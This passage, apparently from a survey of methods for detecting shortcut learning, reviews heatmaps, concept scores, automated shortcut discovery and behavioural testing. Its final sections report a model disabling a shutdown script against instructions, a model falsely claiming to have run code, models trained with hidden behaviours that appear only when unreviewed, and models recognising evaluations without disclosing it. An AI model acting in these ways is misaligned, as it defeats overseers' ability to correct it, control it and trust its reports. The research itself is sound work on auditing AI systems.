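| Faulty and sound models, both on pictures with the artefact | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The top row measures confirmation. The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur, even on blurred pictures. The middle row represents a developer who doesn't know about the artefact and sees only clean pictures. High similarity in this row means the faulty model's heatmaps don't reveal the fault. The bottom row measures false alarms, because a sound model's heatmaps should not resemble those of a model that relies on the artefact.

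The heatmaps gave false alarms that could lead a developer who trusted them to discard a good model. When the researchers gave X-rays with the tag to sound models, which ignored the tag, the similarity between the models' heatmaps and a map of the tag alone was still 0.46 to 0.61. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in sound models (0.76) than in faulty ones (0.71).

Concept activation vectors produced fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested six regions that radiologists examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist. When they also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores revealed the shortcut, but the scores did not reveal the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the six regions, the scores did not differ reliably between faulty and sound models.

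Finding the error from the ranking of training pictures also required someone to choose a tagged test picture and notice the tag. For such a test picture, more of the most influential training pictures had tags too. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the right class. That share improved in faulty models, so it could give a developer false confidence.

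Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible artefacts.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
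| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Going by these median ratings, only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models. Heatmaps and concept scores may have made the others slightly more doubtful, since their median for faulty models was 3 instead of 4, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a release. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model and about a quarter had no familiarity with the field, so specialists might have done better.

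### The dispute over the measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are very hard to interpret. The similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 in the middle row of the heatmap table illustrates the difficulty. It is weak on the study's own scale, which suggests that the faulty models' heatmaps did look different on clean pictures. But the heatmaps of two sound models might differ just as much, so a developer can't tell from the number whether to worry.

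Cardozo and colleagues tested the measures on artificial heatmaps for a toy task. Some heatmaps were ideal, highlighting exactly what the model used, and others were pure noise. On the measure of confirmation, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. On the measure for clean pictures, they scored 0.99 and 1.00 respectively, so neither measure clearly separates ideal heatmaps from noise.

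Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{sound}})$$

where $P_{\text{faulty}}$ and $P_{\text{sound}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this ideal, so the researchers reported accuracy instead, with 0.5 for guessing. On the artificial heatmaps, accuracy was 0.82 for the ideal ones and 0.51 for noise.

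For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
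| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier could often identify a faulty model even from a clean picture of a class unrelated to the artefact. With heatmaps of 3D shapes, it was right at least 98 percent of the time on such pictures, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in them that a person could use.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people can't spot an unknown shortcut with these explanations, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the relevant information. The two groups disagree about whether explanations of clean pictures contain that information at all. Cardozo and colleagues have the better evidence on this, at least for toy pictures.

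Their classifier doesn't solve the problem of discovery, though. It learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the same artefact it later had to detect. A developer who could build such a training set would already know about the shortcut. A fairer test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes, then see whether it recognises models that rely on noise.

### Methods that name the shortcut

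Some newer methods try to describe the shortcut in words, so that a person doesn't have to spot it in a heatmap. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They silence parts of a recording in steps of a tenth of a second to estimate which parts matter, and keep the most important 10 percent. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each of these models, a language model reads its descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists five concepts that recur in that class but not in others. They report a concept only if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

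Bolaños and colleagues trained five classifiers on recordings in which a second sound always accompanied the target sound, and five on recordings without the second sound. They then tested the first five with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of a classifier's accuracy on recordings with the target sound and its accuracy on recordings without it.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Concepts reported |
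|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The drops show that four classifiers had each learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". This is a better test of discovery than the earlier ones because nobody gave the method a list of suspected shortcuts.

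It also raised no false alarms, meaning it never reported the planted sound for any of the six classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. But six classifiers are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 39 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no false alarms in six tries. The count also excludes other odd concepts the method reported, such as "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" for the classifier trained on applause without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the audio-language models misidentifying applause, and "beep" to music that their editing had cut short. But they think "crowd noise" may be a real shortcut that they hadn't planted, since 21 of the 30 recordings had labels related to crowds.

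*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies a similar approach to text. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a true-or-false test that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never". A program keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in each of two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for that label falls. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the average drop is large enough and statistically reliable.

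The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, including many shared words and the presence of negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, relied on six. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other contained "never" or "no". This was one of the strongest patterns in the data, but neither model relied on it, so a search of the data alone would have wrongly suggested that both did.

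Ravuru and Srivastava also found ten strong patterns in each of two sets of film reviews. Only 5 in one set and 8 in the other appeared often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. This result makes sense, because a system should use words of praise to recognise praise.

The main patterns in the sentence task were already well known. The training text of the language model that proposed them may have described them, so finding them again is weaker evidence of discovery than finding unknown patterns would be. *UNMASK* is also a behavioural test that uses only inputs and outputs, so its results support automated searching more than looking inside a model.

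*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier of notes on chest X-rays had learned to associate the phrase "chest examination" with healthy patients. Notes about healthy patients often say that the examination found nothing, while notes about sick patients usually name the disease. Adding the phrase to every note raised the share of healthy cases the classifier recognised by 2.1 percent and lowered the share of sick ones by 2.2 percent. These average effects were small, but the classifier also answered "no finding" for an invented sentence saying that the chest examination had found disease.

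### How many alarms would be real

Tests with planted failures make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because researchers often use equal numbers of faulty and sound models. If few real models have learned a shortcut, most alarms can be false even when the method is fairly accurate.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a company inspects 1,000 models, and 5 percent of them, or 50, have a serious shortcut. The method flags 80 percent of those, which makes 40 real alarms. It also flags 20 percent of the 950 sound models, which makes 190 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

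$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} = \frac{40}{230} \approx 17\%$$

If half of the models had a shortcut, as in a typical experiment, 80 percent of the same method's alarms would be correct.

Reducing false alarms would raise the 17 percent much more than catching more shortcuts would. A method that caught all 50 faulty models but still flagged a fifth of the sound ones would be right in only 21 percent of its alarms. If it still caught 40 but flagged only 2 percent of the sound ones, it would be right in 68 percent of its alarms. Heatmaps' tendency to highlight a tag that the model ignores is therefore a bigger problem than it may seem.

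A high share of false alarms is tolerable if each alarm is easy to check. The company in the example would make about six checks for each shortcut it found, and pasting a tag onto a few hundred pictures takes little time. If each check required new X-rays from another hospital, the company would probably stop following up the alarms. It would not check the ten faulty models that the method missed.

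### Which shortcuts come to light

The shortcuts that these methods find are mostly like the hospital tag, which is local, easy to name and frequent in the data. The blurred background covers much of the picture, and a person who doesn't suspect it may take it for ordinary photography. Automatic methods have the same trouble. Adebayo and colleagues tried one that cuts pictures into segments and treats these as possible concepts. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

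SpRAy can find a large shortcut if the shortcut is simple enough. Delzer and Bender tested it on nine versions of five datasets, each with one known shortcut, and got usable groups in five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the whole background behind a coloured square, but much worse when it was the boldness of a watermark in portraits of smiling and unsmiling people. In one version, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. When the shortcut was gender, which shows in many features of a face at once, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

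Even these results required knowing the shortcut in advance. Delzer and Bender tried many settings and mostly drew the groups by hand, because automatic grouping almost never gave usable ones. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut would have found the same groups.

Poor groups can also make a repair harmful. On pictures of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was size, one correction method raised accuracy from 72.5 to 79.8 percent when it used the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8 percent when it used SpRAy's groups. These accuracies are averages over the four combinations of class and size.

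The best correction method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did not require knowledge of the shortcut. It edits a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the classifier's answer changes to "smiling" but only the watermark has become bolder, the teacher rejects the change, and the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its old label. In a comparison with methods that were given the true groups, it had the highest accuracy in six of the nine versions. It raised accuracy on the squares from 51.1 to 94.5 percent but made no difference on one version of the tissue slides.

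This is a promising way to find unsuspected errors, because the teacher only has to know what a smile looks like. However, the teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on balanced data. With 1,000 pictures and four edits of each, a human teacher would have to make 4,000 judgements.

Some shortcuts appear in different places in different pictures, and averaging heatmaps over a whole dataset can hide them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this by comparing three models on each picture. One is the model under inspection, one does the same task but learned from balanced data, and one predicts the suspected feature, such as a patient's sex. The researchers divide each heatmap into a grid and rank the cells, which gives the lists $u$, $w$ and $v$ for the three models. They then calculate

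$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

where $r_{u|w}$ is what remains of $u$ after removing the part that $w$ predicts, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high $\rho$ means that the inspected model emphasises the same regions as the model for sex, beyond what the balanced model would explain. Grouping pictures by the regions responsible revealed several patterns in each dataset. In one group of portraits from a hair-colour task, the ten most typical pictures were mostly of blond men, and the model got nine of them wrong.

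An inspector must name the suspected feature before using the method, so it shows where a known shortcut acts and which pictures it affects. On chest X-rays, the regions linked to sex were mostly around the breasts and below the lungs. On tissue slides, where the suspected feature was the hospital, the regions were generally spread across the picture and so were less useful to an inspector.

Rare shortcuts are hard to find for a simpler reason. If a shortcut's feature appears in a fraction $q$ of the pictures, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen heatmaps include at least one with the feature is

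$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The source tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who inspects ten heatmaps has an 89 percent chance of seeing the tag at least once. If a feature is on only 1 percent of the pictures, someone who inspects 50 heatmaps has a 39 percent chance of seeing it. If the model's heatmaps look normal on all the other pictures, most people who inspect 50 will see no sign of the error.

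## Telling a wrong rule from a surprising correct one

An inspector who knows which feature a system uses still has to decide whether using it is a mistake. Snow behind a wolf is an easy case, because everyone knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. But people often build these systems to find patterns that nobody knows yet, and some of those patterns will look odd. For example, the small networks that add numbers by turning them into angles follow a correct rule that their makers would hardly have chosen.

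A wrong rule departs from what the makers intended. Because makers want the system to do a job and seldom have intentions about single features, a more practical test is whether the rule would still give right answers when people use the system for that job. An explanation alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on where the data came from and what people will do with the output.

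### A true pattern that was dangerous to act on

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models predicted each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system learned rules that people could read, including the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

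AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a conference talk, reports that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

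Two different risks are involved here:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{send home}))$$

Asthmatic patients may have one risk of dying under their usual care and another if the hospital sends them home. Suppose the risk is 5 percent under usual care and 25 percent at home, while 11 percent of all patients die. (Only the last figure is close to the real data.) A model that has learned the 5 percent treats asthmatics as some of the safest patients and would send them home. Rich Caruana draws the same distinction in a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022). He says the model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

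The rule would have done well in ordinary testing, because the held-out patients with asthma had received intensive care too. The correct rule is also unclear. Caruana (2017) mentions that asthmatics often seek care sooner, which may be another reason fewer of them died. If the hospital sent them home, they would lose the benefit of intensive care but might keep the benefit of coming early. Nobody can ethically send asthmatics home to find out, so an expert has to choose the correction.

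The researchers decided against using neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature one weight. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

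Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate further before removing either pattern.

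Other oddities in the model had different causes. The risk curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range, apparently because the hospitals had recorded normal rates as 0. Risk also jumped at about age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's activity and insurance, and again at about 86, which might be an artefact of the model. A readable model can reveal many such oddities, but explaining them takes knowledge of the hospitals.

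### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

People understood the asthma feature, but image networks also use features that people can't interpret. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes work because they alter *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

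Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $f(x)$ be the value of a feature in picture $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this is still true after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\big] > 0$$

If $y f(x)$ averages 0.3 and an attacker can always lower it by 0.5, the average under attack is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

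Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing pictures slightly so that a network put them in the wrong class, then labelling them with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", which looks like a mistake to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures well, so it must have learned from features that people don't see but that do help predict the correct class.

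Someone who rejects every feature that people can't recognise would therefore reject some that give right answers. Whether this is sensible depends on the job. A program that sorts holiday photographs can safely use non-robust features, but a face-recognition lock can't, because someone may try to fool it.

Later papers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than any feature of the data. A person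 looking at a noisy heatmap can't tell a piece of whisker from a blind spot. Training a second network might help, because a blind spot specific to the first network's weights should be less likely to recur in the second.

### An unexpected signal in an Alzheimer's test

Sometimes experts don't know what the right rule would look like. Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for biology, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks on it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, one kind of chemical mark, so the researchers who inspected the model expected the classifier to rely on it.

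The classifier relied mainly on the length of the fragments. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes finding this with a sparse autoencoder. Nine of the autoencoder's features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on data from 81 people and tested them on 25 people from another study. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

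| Information used | Score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length looks informative, but the intervals are wide and overlap a great deal. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may track either the disease or something that accompanies it. If clinics had stored the patients' blood longer than the healthy volunteers', and DNA broke up in storage, fragment length would identify the patients for a reason unrelated to Alzheimer's. Testing on a second group of people would reveal this only if that group's blood had been stored differently.

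The final classifier did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease, with a score of 0.51. Goodfire interprets this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but differences in sample handling could produce the same result. A larger study that handles everyone's blood the same way would provide better evidence, as would experiments on how the disease might change fragment length.

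### The tank detector

People can also be too quick to believe that a system has learned a wrong rule. In a famous story, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly, but then someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, concludes that this probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under clouds, and whether the network had detected shadows, trees or a difference in how the film was developed. None of them leads back to a primary source.

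The story probably began as a question. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The essay links the talk to a project whose researchers had considered removing overall brightness from the pictures, so their system may not have been able to make this mistake.

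Fredkin's suggestion was sensible, but testing it requires darkening the pictures and checking whether the answers change. An inspector who sees a heatmap highlighting the sky similarly has a plausible explanation that still needs testing.

The essay notes a similar distortion in retellings of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. The researchers built it that way on purpose, to see whether people would notice, but one writer presents it as an accident.

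### Whether readers recognise a wrong rule

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained the husky classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

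| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. Snow is also about the easiest wrong feature to recognise.

Noticing an odd heatmap doesn't always lead people to reject the system. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. For a classifier that relied on the background, most said the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected. Yet its median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with integrated gradients, the same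 as the classifier with no defect got with integrated gradients.

The participants were firmer about classifiers with other faults. When some of the training labels had been wrong, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1. But they based those ratings mostly on visibly wrong predictions rather than on the heatmaps, and a shortcut causes few such errors on familiar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dog breeds.

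Medical training did not solve the problem in a much larger experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 percent. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

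| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval includes a moderate benefit, but most of the harm remained. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To recognise the wrong rule, a clinician had to work out that the bones indicated age, and then that the model gave age far too much weight.

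People can also miss mistakes when they see the whole model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

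In the first experiment, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. The people who saw the weights were worse at noticing the model's mistake, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. Seeing the weights did help people predict the model's output when it used only two features.

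Readable models can still be useful for finding wrong rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they found the weakness by reading the weights, and designed the odd apartments to exploit it. A developer looking for faults is in the researchers' position, not that of a person pricing one apartment after another.

In other experiments, explanations did not even help people predict what a system would do. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested 173 people on classifiers of written reviews, and no type of explanation made them better at guessing the classifiers' answers. Some summaries of the whole model did help them edit reviews to lower its confidence. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people and found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation.

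### What helps a reader

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price before they saw the model. Seeing the model's weights then no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers showed some people a message pointing out the unusual numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for those people but remained for the others. The fourth experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose at random who saw the message.

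An inspector can similarly list the features the system should use before looking at any explanation. If the system uses a feature that isn't on the list, that is only a reason to investigate. Fragment length, for example, would not have been on a list for the Alzheimer's model. A warning combined with concept scores also seemed to help people reject the dog-breed classifiers with planted artefacts.

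Comparing two systems can make a wrong rule easier to see. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one text classifier on online posts about atheism and Christianity, and another on the same posts after removing many words that would not be useful elsewhere. The first scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts but only 57.3 percent on new web pages. The second scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. Online workers who saw explanations of both side by side were good at picking the second, even though it scored lower on held-out posts. A developer usually has no cleaned version to compare with, but could train another model on data from a different source.

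Another kind of contrast is an edited picture that changes the model's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 118 people saw such pictures, LIME explanations or relevance heatmaps. The edited pictures did best on understanding, satisfaction and trust. But the participants were not experts, and more trust is not a benefit if the model is faulty. In another experiment covered by the review, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5 percent, a further gain that could easily be chance.

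*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the features behind a model's correct predictions with those behind its errors, but warns that the two sets may overlap. For example, a network that uses the grass rule relies on grass both when it correctly labels a cow in a meadow and when it labels an empty meadow "cow". The comparison is more informative if the inspector also checks what is missing from the pictures the network gets wrong.

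The asthma rule made sense only after doctors explained how hospitals treated these patients. A language model inspecting the rule may know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also can't tell how a particular hospital treated its patients unless someone gives it that information. The language model in the automated version of the biographies experiment had a fairly easy task by comparison, since it only judged which features had nothing to do with a person's profession. AI auditors also sometimes misread their inspection tools, as "Whether inspection adds anything to testing behaviour" describes.

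## Whether inspection adds anything to testing behaviour

A developer can test whether a classifier uses grass by repainting the grass as sand and checking whether the label changes. The test measures use directly and doesn't require a heatmap or access to the network's weights. Heatmaps, probes and dictionaries give only indirect evidence, which careful researchers confirm with an edit anyway, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on the horse pictures.

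If an edit has to settle the matter in the end, developers might do better to spend their whole budget on edits. This view has become stronger now that language models can propose and run the edits themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a system called CHIVE that does so in four steps:

1. It gives a language model thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
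2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script with a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, "max", rounds down, and adds its second parameter, "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma apparently inferred the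 range from the names instead of working through the arithmetic, which is a shortcut, since a parameter called "max" usually is a maximum.

Nobody had suspected this error beforehand, and it was found without looking at any activations. This kind of investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Claude.

Inspection could still help suggest what to test, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that too. They took four behaviours of Claude whose causes natural language autoencoders had helped to find, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause. The right cause was among the first three guesses in 60 to 100 percent of samples, depending on the behaviour and the model. They knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a model can list the likely causes and an agent can test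 each one, inspection adds little.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a similar case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers started with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a line saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini then complied every time, so they did not need to inspect the model's internals.

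### When nobody tries the right input

A behavioural test can find a wrong rule only if a person or agent tries an input where the rule changes the system's behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how poorly testing can work without such an input. They trained five small language models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the responses. When told this, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models had no such hidden behaviour.

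The researchers tried ten ways of provoking all ten models without mentioning review, such as writing the first words of the model's answer, and collected 100 responses per model for each method. The hidden behaviours appeared about equally often in the trained models and the controls, so the researchers could not tell them apart with these tests.

Kane and colleagues then used a method that is neither an ordinary behavioural test nor inspection. They briefly trained each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only about 5 percent of the adjustable weights. A model that already had the behaviour picked it up faster than its control did. To compare behaviours, they divide the score after this limited training by the score after training all the adjustable weights:

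$$R = \frac{\text{score with a fraction } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{score with all of them}}$$

The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. With 5 percent of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. But the auditor has to name the behaviour first, and here a large automated search of prompts had already found it. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

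Testing can miss a wrong rule if no test input triggers it, and inspection doesn't automatically solve this problem. A heatmap or an attribution graph explains the system's behaviour on one input, so someone still has to run an input that triggers the rule. Inspection has an advantage here only if the rule also leaves some trace in the activations on ordinary inputs.

### Models that recognise a test

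Behavioural tests also become less informative when a model recognises them, because it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

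A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the possibility, and mentioning it in the output at least alerts the tester. Other models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an earlier AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The previous model identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

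Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of a test failing for this reason. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0 percent. The DeepMind team says Sonnet had become better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Some of this may come from the intervention itself, since changing activations can push them outside their natural range. Even so, trusting the first result would have been a mistake, and the intervention gave good reason to doubt it.

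Natural language autoencoders can help show which tests have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether the autoencoder's description of any of them mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never said that it suspected a test.

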